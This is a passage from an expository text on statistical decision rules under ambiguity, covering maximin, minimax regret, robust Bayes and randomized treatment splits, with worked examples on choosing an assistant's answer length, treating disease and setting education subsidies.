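| The order stays the same if a coin toss may replace every option with the same alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| The rule works without a prior | No | Yes | Yes |

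Maximin fails the coin-toss requirement, a form of the independence axiom, for much the same reason that constants affect it. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, but a coin toss may replace either choice with an option worth 20 units in state 1 and nothing in state 2. A then yields an average of 10 units in state 1 and 5 in state 2, while B yields 13 and 2.5, so the maximin choice switches from B to A.

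A single prior also makes plans consistent over time. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* describes the standard result that if a plan has the highest expected welfare before the data arrive, the action it specifies is still the best one after the agent updates its beliefs.

But coherence does not make a prior credible. The developers who put the mean of *f* at 0.3 and 0.5 are equally coherent, and at least one is recommending the wrong style. Manski argues that the probabilities in Savage's theorem are mathematical constructs that follow from a pattern of hypothetical choices and need not have any relation to reality. He wants a decision maker to start from what she actually believes and wants to achieve. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) similarly calls Bayesian decisions potentially compelling when the prior is credible.

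### Several priors at once

People often have some beliefs about the state but cannot settle on one prior. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey alternatives for such cases. One of them, robust Bayes, uses a set of priors and judges each action by its worst average welfare or regret across the set. This is the expected welfare rule if the set contains only one prior, and maximin or minimax regret if it contains every possible prior.

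If the developers agree that the mean of *f* is between 0.45 and 0.7, the mean contrast lies between +0.5 and +3. Every prior in the set then favours full answers, even though brief answers might actually be better. If they agree only that the mean is between 0.3 and 0.5, the mean contrast lies between −1 and +1, so some priors favour full answers and others favour brief ones. Maximizing the lowest expected welfare would then lead to an even split.

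A common version in econometrics uses one prior for the quantities that the data measure and allows every possible belief about the rest. In the trial, the developers would use a single prior over the two percentages and keep every value of *f*. The data can correct that prior, and the decision does not depend on a guess about *f* that no data could correct.

### Before or after seeing the data

An agent with several priors can choose differently depending on when it evaluates its options. It can choose a plan before the data arrive, with an action for each possible result, or it can wait for the result, update every prior and then choose. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues compare the two approaches using regret.

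In one of their examples, a planner uses a trial in one population to decide whether to introduce a policy in another. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the policy's effect in the trial population is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The effect in the other population may differ from this by up to 2 in either direction, so it lies between −1 and 3 if the trial population's effect is +1, and between −3 and 1 if it is −1. The planner sees only a noisy estimate of the effect in the trial population, and can introduce the policy with any probability.

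| Standard error of the estimate | Probability of introducing the policy, judged before the data | Probability, judged after the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% if the estimate is positive, 0% if negative | 75% if positive, 25% if negative |
| 1 | For example, 87% if positive, 13% if negative | 75% if positive, 25% if negative |

The 75% is the minimax-regret share *u*/(*u* + *l*) for an effect between −1 and 3. When the planner judges a plan in advance, the noise in the estimate provides some of the hedging. If the effect in the trial population is +1 and the standard error is 2, the estimate is positive in about 69% of possible trials, so a plan that follows its sign introduces the policy that often. With a standard error of 1, this rises to 84%, above 75%, so the planner also has to randomize. After the estimate arrives, its noise can no longer provide hedging, so the planner randomizes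 in both rows.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that when the planner may randomize, the two approaches agree only if the direction of the effect in the trial population determines its direction in the other population. Whenever the direction remains ambiguous, the best choice after seeing the data is to randomize. When the estimate is accurate enough relative to the remaining ambiguity, many plans are equally good in advance, and some of these also randomize. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues do not recommend either approach over the other.

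Minimax regret without priors can also produce a plan that looks bad once the data arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* discusses an example from Stoye in which 550 of 1,000 patients recover with an old treatment and 99 of 100 recover with a new one. A well-known minimax-regret rule subtracts half the number of patients in each group from the number of recoveries and selects the treatment with the larger result. The old treatment gets 50 and the new one gets 49, so the rule selects the old treatment, even though its recovery rate is 55% and the new one's is 99%.

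The example is extreme because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns each patient to a group, and coin flips would almost never put 1,000 patients in one group and 100 in the other. But *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* also reports simulated trials with 1,000 patients in which the rule sometimes rejected a treatment that a standard statistical test would have accepted. This happened most often when recovery rates were close to 0% or 100%.

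Waiting for the data before choosing avoids this kind of reversal but can distort the decision maker's original beliefs. In an example from Lim, a policy's effect is equally likely to be negative, between −3 and −1, or positive, between 1 and 3. The decision maker also believes that the average effect is zero, so if the negative effect averages −2, the positive one must average +2. Before any data arrive, always introducing the policy therefore has an expected effect of zero under every prior in her set.

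Suppose a study reports the correct sign 90% of the time. After a negative report, the worst prior is the one with average effects of −3 and +3, which gives an expected effect of −2.4. After a positive report, the worst prior is the one with −1 and +1, which gives +0.8. The two reports are equally likely, so always introducing the policy appears to have an expected effect of −0.8, although it is zero under every prior she started with. The calculation combines large effects after a negative report with small effects after a positive one, which no prior in her original set does.

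Lim therefore recommends judging after seeing the data only if the set of priors lets beliefs within each identified set vary independently of beliefs within the others. In the trial of brief and full answers, a set that allows any *f* for each possible pair of percentages would meet this condition. A set that requires *f* to average 0.5 across all pairs would violate it, because a higher *f* for one pair would force a lower *f* for another.

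## How does a limited amount of data change the choice?

If the developers know exactly what percentage of people choose full answers under each default, minimax regret recommends giving full answers to 60% of users. A small trial would give them only rough estimates of those percentages, so the agent would face sampling error as well as ambiguity about the default-followers' tastes. Perhaps surprisingly, an agent using minimax regret can hedge less when it has less data. If the trial is small enough, it commits to the action that looks better.

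### When to follow the sign of the estimate

Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, study this problem in a simple model. The agent sees an estimate *m*, normally distributed around *μ* with known standard error *σ*. The welfare contrast that matters for the decision may differ from *μ* by up to *k* in either direction. For instance, *μ* might be a policy's effect on trial volunteers, while the agent needs to know its effect on everyone. The standard error *σ* measures the noise in the estimate, and *k* measures the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data.

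For each possible estimate, a decision rule gives the probability of taking the new action or the share of people who receive it. Qiu and Stoye judge a rule by its largest expected regret. They average the regret in each state over all the estimates the trial might have produced, then take the highest average across states. Opocher points out that such a guarantee applies to the procedure, not to the recommendation from any particular sample.

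Their theorem has two cases. If

*k* ≤ *σ*√(π/2),

where π is the number 3.14…, then *k* is at most about 1.25*σ*. Minimax regret takes the new action whenever the estimate is positive and keeps the old one otherwise, just as it would without any ambiguity.

If *k* is larger, the agent can minimize its largest expected regret with this rule:

- Keep the old action if *m* is below −*k*\*.
- Take the new action with probability (*m* + *k*\*)/(2*k*\*) if *m* is between −*k*\* and *k*\*.
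- Take the new action if *m* is above *k*\*.

The cutoff *k*\* is the positive solution of

*k*\*/(2*k*) − 1/2 + Φ(−*k*\*/*σ*) = 0,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The cutoff is always smaller than *k*. The agent therefore sometimes commits even though the estimated range for the contrast, from *m* − *k* to *m* + *k*, includes both positive and negative values.

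### The game against Nature

The proof treats the problem as Wald's game against Nature. When *k* is large, Nature's best strategy is to set *μ* to zero and toss a fair coin to decide whether the contrast is +*k* or −*k*. The estimate then contains no information about which action is better. Every rule has an average regret of *k*/2 against this strategy, so every rule's largest expected regret is at least *k*/2.

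We still need a rule whose expected regret never exceeds *k*/2. Suppose the contrast is *μ* + *k*, the highest value that *μ* allows. The expected regret is then (*μ* + *k*) times the probability that the agent keeps the old action. As *μ* rises slightly above zero, a mistake causes more regret but becomes less likely. These two effects must cancel out at *μ* = 0, or moving *μ* slightly up or down would increase the expected regret. They cancel when the probability of taking the new action rises by 1/(2*k*) per unit of *μ*, and the equation for *k*\* expresses this condition.

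If the agent follows the sign of the estimate, this probability rises at a rate of about 0.4/*σ* near zero, which is faster than 1/(2*k*) when the data are precise. The rule is then vulnerable when *μ* is slightly negative but the contrast is strongly positive, because the estimate usually points to the wrong action. Mixing makes the agent respond more gradually. When the data are noisy, the probability already rises slowly, and slowing it further by mixing would make the rule worse.

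### Small trials of brief and full answers

No published study applies this theorem to a trial like the one of brief and full answers, but the trial's numbers fit the theorem's form. The contrast between full and brief answers runs from −4 to +6 units per user, so the estimate is +1 and *k* is 5. The table shows what the rule recommends at different levels of noise. The trial sizes are based on each trial finding the same 40% and 65%, with half the users under each default.

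| Standard error *σ* | Approximate number of users | Cutoff *k*\* | Share given full answers | Largest expected regret from following the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | none | 100% | 2.50 |
| 3 | 42 | 4.2 | 62% | 2.55 |
| 2 | 94 | 4.9 | 60% | 2.77 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 60% | 3.83 |

With a standard error of 4, the limit for following the sign is 5.01, just above *k*, so everyone gets full answers. With a standard error of 3, the limit is 3.76 and the agent mixes. The share getting full answers changes gradually between the two, and is about 85% at a standard error of 3.9. As the noise disappears, *k*\* approaches *k* and the share approaches (1 + 5)/10, or 60%, which is the minimax-regret share when the percentages are known.

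The last column shows why an agent with more data should stop following the sign of the estimate. Suppose *μ* is −1 but full answers are actually better by 4 units. With a standard error of 4, the estimate is still positive in 40% of trials, and users get full answers in those trials. With a standard error of 0.6, it is positive in only 5% of trials.

The minimax-regret rule has a largest expected regret of 2.5 units in every row, so by this measure a trial of 23 users is as good as one of a million. But a larger trial reduces regret in easier states. If *μ* were 6, full answers would be better whatever the default-followers wanted. An agent that follows the sign of its estimate would choose brief answers in about 7% of trials with a standard error of 4, but almost never with a trial of 1,000 users.

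The commitment in the first row also depends on measuring performance by average regret. If the agent averages squared regret instead, the minimax rule always splits, as Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023) show in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*.

### When the amount of ambiguity is also an estimate

The theorem treats *k* as known, which is a serious simplification for a small trial. Here *k* is 20 times the gap between the two percentages, so it comes from the same data as the estimate and has the same standard error. With 1,000 users, *k* is 5 with a standard error of 0.6. That error hardly matters, because the recommended share would be 61% if *k* were 4.4 and 59% if it were 5.6. With 23 users, the standard error is 4, so the developers cannot tell whether *k* is above or below the limit of 5.01. The theorem's advice to commit is therefore least reliable in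 small trials, which are the ones it applies to.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, encounter this problem in a trial where some of the recorded outcomes are unusable. If the share of unusable outcomes is unknown, then in the worst state all of them are unusable and the data are uninformative. Their main theorem does not cover this case, so they modify their method to handle it. In the trial of answer styles, the equivalent would be a population in which everybody follows the default.

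For other problems, their advice depends on how much data the agent has. If the data are so plentiful that only the ambiguity matters, the agent can put the estimated bounds into the formula *u*/(*u* + *l*). If the data are so scarce that the ambiguity hardly matters by comparison, it can ignore the ambiguity. In between, it should weigh the ambiguity against the scarcity of data, as in the theorem.

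Montiel Olea and colleagues also explain why the usual large-sample approximation does not help in the intermediate case. If *k* stays fixed while the sample grows, the noise eventually becomes negligible, and too many rules look equally good. They therefore study a sequence of problems in which *k* shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. The ambiguity in a real problem is not expected to shrink this way, but the assumption keeps both noise and ambiguity in the analysis and justifies using the normal model for data that are only approximately normal.

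The results also cover cases where the amount of ambiguity depends on *μ*. Suppose a government is considering a tax on a good and knows how much people buy at the old price. An experiment gives it an estimate of how much they would buy at the new price, but it has no data on the prices in between. The loss to consumers depends on the shape of the demand curve between the two prices, and the more demand falls, the wider the range of possible losses. The minimax regret rule still commits to one action when the noise is large enough, but the estimate at which it switches from one action to the other is generally not zero.

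### Why weaker criteria do not settle the choice

A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that every rule is admissible when the data are normally distributed and the sign of the contrast is ambiguous for some range of *μ*. This includes a rule that gives full answers only when the trial favours brief ones. An agent in this setting therefore cannot use admissibility instead of minimax regret to choose between rules.

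To see why, suppose a second rule dominated the first. When *μ* is near zero, the contrast could be positive or negative. If the second rule took the new action more often than the first at such a *μ*, it would do worse when the contrast is negative, and if it took the action less often, it would do worse when the contrast is positive. The two rules must therefore take the new action equally often at every *μ* in this range. With normally distributed estimates, that is possible only if the rules are identical.

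Without ambiguity, admissibility rules out much more, leaving only the rules that take the new action whenever the estimate exceeds some fixed cutoff.

The result depends on the kind of noise. In one counterexample, the estimate of *μ* has an error uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and *k* is also 1. The new action must then be better if the estimate is above 2 and worse if it is below −2. A rule that chooses the better action in those cases and otherwise tosses a coin dominates one that always tosses a coin.

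Maximin selects a rule that ignores the data. If the old action has a known value, any rule that responds to normally distributed data will sometimes take the new action when it is worse, so no such rule can guarantee as much welfare as always keeping the old action. A maximin agent therefore keeps the old action however favourable the estimate for the new one is. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this under a somewhat weaker condition.

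In the running example, neither style of answer has a known value, so their theorem does not apply directly. But an even split yields 10 units per user in every state, and the argument about admissibility implies that any other rule yields less than 10 in some state. A maximin agent that had to choose its rule before the trial would therefore split users evenly, even if 95% of users then chose full answers under both defaults.

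### Many rules with the same largest regret

Minimax regret does use the data, but when *k* exceeds 1.25*σ* it no longer selects a single rule. An earlier solution by Stoye takes the new action with probability

Φ(*m* / √(2*k*<sup>2</sup>/π − *σ*<sup>2</sup>)).

Stoye's rule has the same largest expected regret, *k*/2, as the rule with the cutoff *k*\*. So does any weighted average of the two, so there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. These rules can lead to noticeably different choices. With a standard error of 2, *k* = 5 and an estimate of +5, all users get full answers under the cutoff rule, while 93% get them under Stoye's.

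Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if a minimax-regret rule in this model never lowers the share given the new action when the estimate rises, it must mix for some estimates. An agent could avoid open randomization by using, say, the fifth decimal place of the estimate in place of a coin toss, but such a rule would be hard to defend because a small increase in the estimate could switch everyone from the new action back to the old one.

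Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the minimax-regret rule that mixes least often, because officials may be reluctant to treat similar people differently. Among the minimax-regret rules that treat the two actions symmetrically and respond most strongly to estimates near zero, the cutoff rule mixes over the narrowest range of estimates. Stoye's rule mixes at every estimate, although it gives one action only a tiny share when the estimate is far from zero.

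The cutoff rule also tends to do better away from the worst case. For example, when *μ* is 5, *k* is 5 and the standard error is 2, the largest expected regret is about 0.8 units under the cutoff rule and 1.1 under Stoye's rule. For many combinations of *k* and *σ*, including those in the running example where the agent mixes, the cutoff rule does at least as well at every value of *μ*.

An analyst can also use the cutoff rule to calculate how much ambiguity there can be before a recommendation changes. With an estimate of +1 and a standard error of 2, the agent would give everyone full answers for *k* up to about 2.6, even though the sign of the contrast is in doubt once *k* exceeds 1. With a standard error of 0.6, it would do so only for *k* up to about 1.1. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest this calculation for studies in which an unmeasured factor may have biased the estimate.

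When several studies are available, large ambiguity can make some of them irrelevant. In one example, a policy maker has estimates from two other countries, and the policy's effect can change by at most 2.5 for each unit of difference between countries. The first country differs from the policy maker's own by 7.5 units, and its estimate has a standard error of 3.9. The second differs by 7.9 units, and its estimate has a standard error of 2.4. The cutoff rule is still a minimax-regret rule here, and it uses only the first estimate, even though the second is more precise and comes from a country that is almost as similar.

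### Schools in Burkina Faso and student subsidies in Colombia

Many programmes select people by a score, so the data show the programme's effect at the cutoff but not further away. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2021) generalized Stoye's earlier theorem to such problems. Yata applied it to a programme in Burkina Faso that scored 293 villages and built primary schools in 132 of them. He asked whether to build schools in the highest-scoring 20% of the remaining villages, and assumed a limit on how quickly average enrolment, with or without a new school, could change with the score. For a plausible range of limits, the minimax regret choice was not to build them, because the expansion would not be cost-effective.

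Qiu and Stoye studied a Colombian programme that subsidized higher education for students who met cutoffs for ability and family wealth. They asked whether the government should raise the ability cutoff by 8, 32 or 38 points, close to changes Colombia later made. The programme cost $12,234 per student on average. Qiu and Stoye valued its benefit at $59,744 times the increase in a student's probability of attending college.

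The data identify the effect on students at the old cutoff. From this, Qiu and Stoye estimated that raising the cutoff would lose about $6,350 for each student who no longer qualified, with a standard error of about $1,100. Students between the old and new cutoffs might benefit more or less than those at the old one. The table shows the recommended probability of raising the cutoff, with *k* in brackets, for three limits on how much the effect could change per point of ability.

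| Largest change in effect per point | Raise by 8 points | Raise by 32 points | Raise by 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 0% ($974) | 0% ($3,604) | 0% ($4,079) |
| 1 percentage point | 0% ($1,947) | 6% ($7,208) | 11% ($8,158) |
| 1.5 percentage points | 0% ($2,921) | 21% ($10,811) | 24% ($12,237) |

The rule ignores ambiguity altogether when *k* is below about $1,400, which is true only of the first entry, where *k* is $974. In four other cases the rule allows mixing but doesn't mix because the estimate is too negative. In the remaining four, it gives some weight to raising the cutoff, because students well above the old cutoff might benefit too little to justify the cost.

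Qiu and Stoye's limits on how quickly the effect can change are somewhat arbitrary, though even the smallest exceeds their rough guess from the data. They also assume that they know the distribution of students' scores and that the estimate is exactly normal with a known variance. They call these assumptions "leaps of faith".

### Finding the rules by computer

Few problems have formulas this simple, and finding a minimax rule can be computationally intractable. Researchers have therefore adapted methods for solving games. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) start with a list of simple rules, each of which takes the new action above a different cutoff. They then use a computer to search for the best probabilities of choosing each rule. Choosing a cutoff uniformly at random between −*k*\* and *k*\* would give exactly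 the mixing rule in Qiu and Stoye's theorem.

Their method, called the Hedge algorithm, gives every rule the same weight at first and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the state in which the current mixture has the largest expected regret.
2. Calculate the expected regret of each simple rule in that state.
3. Multiply each rule's weight by exp(−*η* × its regret), where *η* is a small fixed number, so that rules with high regret lose weight.

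The final answer averages the probabilities from all the rounds. If there are *I* rules and none has an expected regret above *M*, the largest regret of this average is within *ε* of the lowest achievable after

2*M*<sup>2</sup> ln(*I*)/*ε*<sup>2</sup>

rounds. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many rounds, while adding more rules to the list increases the number only slowly.

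Aradillas Fernández and colleagues tested the method on the model above with *σ* = 1 and *k* = 2, where the lowest achievable value of the largest regret is exactly 1. They used 500 cutoffs and allowed an error of 0.1, which required 7,953 rounds and took about 30 seconds on a personal computer. The algorithm's estimate was 1.0033, well within the allowed error.

Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, use a different method, in which the agent and Nature repeatedly respond to each other's past choices. They restrict both sides to a finite list of options, while the Hedge algorithm needs a finite list only for the agent. But the Hedge algorithm also needs a fast way to find the worst state in every round. This was easy in the test because it only meant solving a few one-dimensional problems, but Qiu and Stoye caution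 that neither method has yet proved practical for much harder problems.

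## When is splitting or randomizing better than committing?

In Manski's x-pox example, discussed earlier, everyone in a community has a fatal disease, one of two treatments works, and there is no time to find out which. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either the whole community survives or nobody does, while an even split saves half for certain. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either plan.

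A single patient can't hedge like this, because she takes one treatment and either lives or dies. Patients choosing for themselves wouldn't produce a split either. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, supposes that everyone believes there is a 70% chance that treatment B is the one that works. Everyone would then choose B, leaving a 30% chance that everyone dies.

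### Splitting and tossing one coin

The agency could also toss one coin to choose a single treatment for everybody. Each patient would have a 50% chance of survival, as with an even split, but there would also be a 50% chance that the whole community dies. If the agency instead tossed a separate coin for each patient in a large population, about half the patients would get each treatment, so the result would be close to an even split.

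The choice between brief and full answers shows the same difference. Full answers may be better than brief ones by up to 6 units per user or worse by up to 4, and under minimax regret, 60% of users get them. The table compares this split with two ways of treating all users alike.

| Plan | Regret if full answers are better by 6 | Regret if brief answers are better by 4 | Largest expected regret | Largest realized regret |
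|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers for everyone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Full answers for 60% of users | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| One draw for everyone, with a 60% chance of full answers | 0 or 6 | 0 or 4 | 2.4 | 6 |

The single draw matches the split on average, but its worst realized result is worse than that of giving everyone full answers.

An agent with only one user cannot split users between styles, but it can randomize. Suppose she gains 20 units from her preferred style and nothing from the other, and the agent cannot tell which she prefers. Committing to either style risks a regret of 20. Choosing by a fair coin flip reduces the largest expected regret to 10, although the realized regret can still be 20.

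Researchers who allow randomization usually evaluate it before the draw. For example, *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) minimizes the largest expected regret when selecting a set of items whose costs lie in known intervals. Allowing random choices corresponds to letting items be partly included, which usually makes such problems easier to solve. The draw still selects a single set, whose regret may be large.

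### Before or after the toss

Decision theorists disagree about whether flipping a coin to choose between bets protects against ambiguity. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, traces the dispute to an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. People are typically indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, but they prefer a lottery with a known 50% chance of the same prize. Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that anyone with a coin can create that lottery. Betting on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever colour the ball is.

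Saito replies that she faces the ambiguity again as soon as the coin lands, because she then holds a bet on one colour. The coin would remove the ambiguity completely if somebody drew the ball first and then tossed the coin to decide which colour wins. An axiom that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed in 1963 treats the two orders as equally good. Saito drops this axiom and values a plan as

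*θ* × (worst case of the average over the coin) + (1 − *θ*) × (average over the coin of the worst cases).

For the single user, flipping the coin gives an average of 10 units whichever style she prefers, so the first worst case is 10. Once the coin has landed, either style might be worth nothing to her, so the second is zero. The coin is therefore worth 10*θ*, while committing is worth zero. Raiffa's argument corresponds to *θ* = 1. A person with *θ* = 0 is indifferent between flipping the coin and committing, and one with a negative *θ* prefers to commit.

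People may like, dislike or be indifferent to tossing a coin before the state is settled. Saito reports an experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler in which 35 people liked randomization that came after the state was settled. Of these, 17 were indifferent to a coin tossed beforehand, and the other 18 included some who liked it and some who disliked it. These results describe people's attitudes, but an agent that chooses for others still needs a reason to adopt one of them.

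Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, give a reason to dislike randomizing. In their example, someone who knows little about Athens or Beijing chooses between a $100 bet on the temperature in Athens and a similar bet on Beijing. If she tosses a coin to choose, both temperatures matter to her, and she still ends up with an ambiguous bet. In their model, she can narrow the range of probabilities she considers, with mental effort.

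Suppose, for illustration, that her lowest probability of winning is 30% for each city, and that thinking hard about a city raises it to 40% but takes effort she values at $6. If she commits to Athens, thinking about it is worthwhile, and the bet is worth $40 − $6 = $34 to her. If she is going to toss a coin, thinking about one city gains her only $5 on average, which is less than the $6 of effort, so she thinks about neither city and the coin is worth $30.

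The effect of randomizing also depends on when the unknown facts are settled. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models a case where some are settled before the person acts and the rest afterwards, so randomizing may remove only some of the effect of ambiguity. The user's taste does not depend on how the agent's coin lands, so the coin gives her a 50% chance of getting the style she prefers. This would not be true if an opponent could see the coin and then choose her taste.

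Raiffa's case for randomizing is stronger when the agent makes many separate decisions. If it tosses a new coin for each of many users, about half of them get the style they prefer, whatever their tastes are, so the effect is about the same as splitting the users between the two styles. The case is weaker for a single decision. The coin gives an even chance of the better option but does not limit the loss if the worse one comes up, and an agent that reconsiders after the toss has the same reason to toss again.

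### When a low average is especially bad

An agent that has a prior and maximizes the plain average of users' benefits has no reason to split, except to learn from comparing the results. This changes if its welfare function is concave, meaning that each additional unit of average benefit adds less welfare than the one before.

In x-pox, suppose that the agency values the logarithm of the survival rate and gives treatment B a 70% chance of working. If a share *δ* of people receive B, expected welfare is

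0.7 log *δ* + 0.3 log(1 − *δ*),

which is highest at *δ* = 0.7. The agency gives B to 70% of people, although it would have given B to everyone if it valued the survival rate itself. Manski would want a function that falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero, but he is not sure which. With −1/*s*², another function he considers, where *s* is the survival rate, the share receiving B falls to 57%.

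The same reasoning applies to the assistant, although no published study has tried it there. Suppose that the share of users who prefer full answers is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.65. If a share *δ* of users get full answers, average welfare is 12 − 4*δ* in the first case and 7 + 6*δ* in the second. With logarithmic welfare, the best share satisfies

6/(7 + 6*δ*) = 4/(12 − 4*δ*),

so *δ* = 44/48, or about 92%. But the benefit of this split is tiny. It is as good as a guaranteed 10.21 units per user, compared with 10.20 for giving everyone full answers. As we saw earlier, a uniform prior over the whole range removes the reason to split altogether, because the extreme cases become less likely.

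A concave function has more effect when the stakes are large relative to the average. In the earlier cancer example, patients live for 12 months on average with the existing treatment, and for either 4 or 60 months with the new one. Suppose now that the hospital can split its patients and values the logarithm of average survival. Manski's formula for this kind of choice gives the new treatment to a share

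*δ* = *α*(*β̄* − *α*) / [(*α* − *β*<sub>0</sub>)(*β*<sub>1</sub> − *α*)],

where *α* is 12, *β*<sub>0</sub> is 4, *β*<sub>1</sub> is 60 and *β̄* is the average survival that the hospital expects from the new treatment. If the formula gives a number below zero or above one, the hospital commits.

| Probability that the new treatment gives 60 months | Share receiving it, plain average | Share receiving it, logarithm |
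|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 28% |
| 50% | 100% | 63% |
| 75% | 100% | 100% |

Minimax regret splits patients between the treatments under either welfare function, giving the new treatment to 86% of them with the plain average and 55% with the logarithm. Manski proves that it splits under any increasing welfare function that meets a mild continuity condition, as long as there are two actions and each is better in some state. As with the plain average, the largest regrets from the two kinds of mistake are equal at some share between none and all.

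A Bayesian needs a substantive reason to use the concave function. Extinction is a good one, since a survival rate of zero is far worse than two survival rates of 50%. A company seems to have little reason to treat a few units of satisfaction with answer length this way. If the function instead curves the other way, so that each additional unit adds more than the last, a Bayesian generally commits, as Manski points out in his lectures in CeMMAP's *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023).

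### When large regrets count for more

Limited data can give an agent a reason to split even without ambiguity. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) imagine a trial of a new treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures. An agent that follows the average result treats everyone, but it would have treated nobody if one success had been a failure.

They propose to minimize the average of squared regret, which equals the square of the average regret plus its variance. A rule that is usually right but sometimes very wrong therefore scores badly. When the trial identifies the treatment's effect, their minimax rule treats a share

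exp(2*at*) / [1 + exp(2*at*)]

of the population, where *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and *a* is about 1.23. In the example, this share is 54%, and it would drop only to 46% if one success became a failure.

This stability comes with higher average regret. Suppose that a treatment's true effect is 1 and the agent sees a single estimate with a standard error of 1. If it follows the sign of the estimate, it has a 16% chance of treating nobody and losing the whole benefit. With the squared-regret rule, the chance of losing more than 95% of the benefit is only 1.4%, but average regret rises from 0.16 to 0.21 because the rule withholds the treatment from some people even when the evidence for it is good. Kitagawa and colleagues see no compelling reason to look only at average regret, but this doesn't settle how much extra weight large regrets deserve, and squaring is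 one convenient choice among many.

*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* shows that the formula keeps its form in the model where the true contrast may differ from the measured one by up to *k*. The number *a* then falls below 1.23, and the share moves towards one half as *k* grows. In the trial with 23 users, the estimate is +1 and the standard error is 4, so *t* is 0.25. The squared-regret rule would give full answers to between 50% and 65% of users, depending on *k*, while the rule based on average regret gives them to everyone.

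Squaring regret also distinguishes a split from a single draw for everyone. If the developers know the trial percentages exactly, the 60–40 split is still the minimax choice, because the share that equalizes the two regrets also equalizes their squares. Its largest squared regret is 2.4², or 5.76. The best single draw selects full answers with 69% probability, and its largest expected squared regret is about 11.1. An agent that dislikes large realized losses therefore has a reason to prefer the split, which average regret does not capture.

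### Shared outcomes, spillovers and costs

Splitting requires that the agent can treat people separately. Manski's counterexample is climate policy. A government could impose different emissions rules on different households and firms, but everyone would still live in the same climate, so a mistaken policy would affect the whole population. An agent that chooses a single outcome for everybody can still randomize, but it cannot hedge by splitting.

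Spillovers cause a milder version of this problem. In *Social Planning with Partial Knowledge of Social Interactions*, Manski studies cases in which a person's outcome depends on other people's treatments as well as her own. The agent then cannot predict the result of a split by averaging the results of the two uniform policies. If colleagues share an assistant's answers, for example, a mixture of styles may annoy them even if each style would work well alone. Spillovers can also favour a mixture, as when vaccinating some people protects the rest.

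Running two policies may cost more than running one. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, notes that large fixed costs can stop minimax regret from splitting. The threshold is easy to calculate for the assistant. Suppose that offering two styles costs *C* units per user. The 60–40 split then has a largest regret of 2.4 + *C*, compared with 4 for giving everyone full answers, so the agent should split only if *C* is below 1.6. In general, if the contrast runs from −*l* to +*u* and *l* is the smaller number, splitting is worthwhile only if it costs less than

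*l* − *ul*/(*u* + *l*) = *l*²/(*u* + *l*).

This threshold can be very low when the range is lopsided. If full answers could be 18 units better but at most 0.4 units worse, minimax regret without costs gives brief answers to about 2% of users. A cost of 0.01 units per user would make the agent commit to full answers.

A compromise action can also remove the need to split. Suppose medium-length answers were worth 9.6 units when *s* is 0.40 and 10.6 when it is 0.65, the same as the 60–40 split. Giving everyone medium answers would then have the same largest regret as the split, 2.4. If medium answers were worth half a unit more in both states, their largest regret would be 1.9, and they would be better than the split.

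### Equal treatment

Splitting gives different treatments to people whom the agent cannot tell apart, which seems to violate the principle that equals deserve equal treatment. Manski replies that a random split gives everyone the same chance of each treatment, so people are treated equally beforehand and unequally only after treatments are assigned. He points out that Americans have accepted this kind of equality in random tax audits, jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery. Medical ethics also permits it in randomized trials when doctors do not know which treatment is better.

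The reply holds only if the split is random. If the developers gave brief answers to whichever users were least likely to complain, users would not have equal chances. Manski also concedes that democracies usually insist on equality afterwards, for instance by charging the same tax to people with the same income, and that the lotteries he mentions had purposes other than coping with ambiguity. He considers it an open question whether people would accept such lotteries more widely.

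An agent can include a concern about unequal treatment in its welfare function. Manski does this by subtracting a fixed amount whenever people receive different treatments, so the 1.6-unit threshold applies here too. If the developers think unequal treatment is worse than losing 1.6 units per user, they should give everyone full answers.

A planner who dislikes inequality may prefer to commit. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (Zambrano, 2025) measures welfare by the outcome that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody received it. Suppose this is the square of the average square root, survival in x-pox is worth 20 units and death is worth 0, and each treatment is equally likely to be the one that works. Splitting saves half the people, so welfare is 5 for certain, although the average outcome is 10. Committing gives welfare of either 20 or 0, which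 averages 10. A planner who fears a low average outcome may still prefer to split, because splitting guarantees an average of 10 while committing risks 0.

Flipping one coin for the whole population would give people equal chances and equal treatment afterwards. In the x-pox example, however, it would mean a 50% chance that everyone dies.

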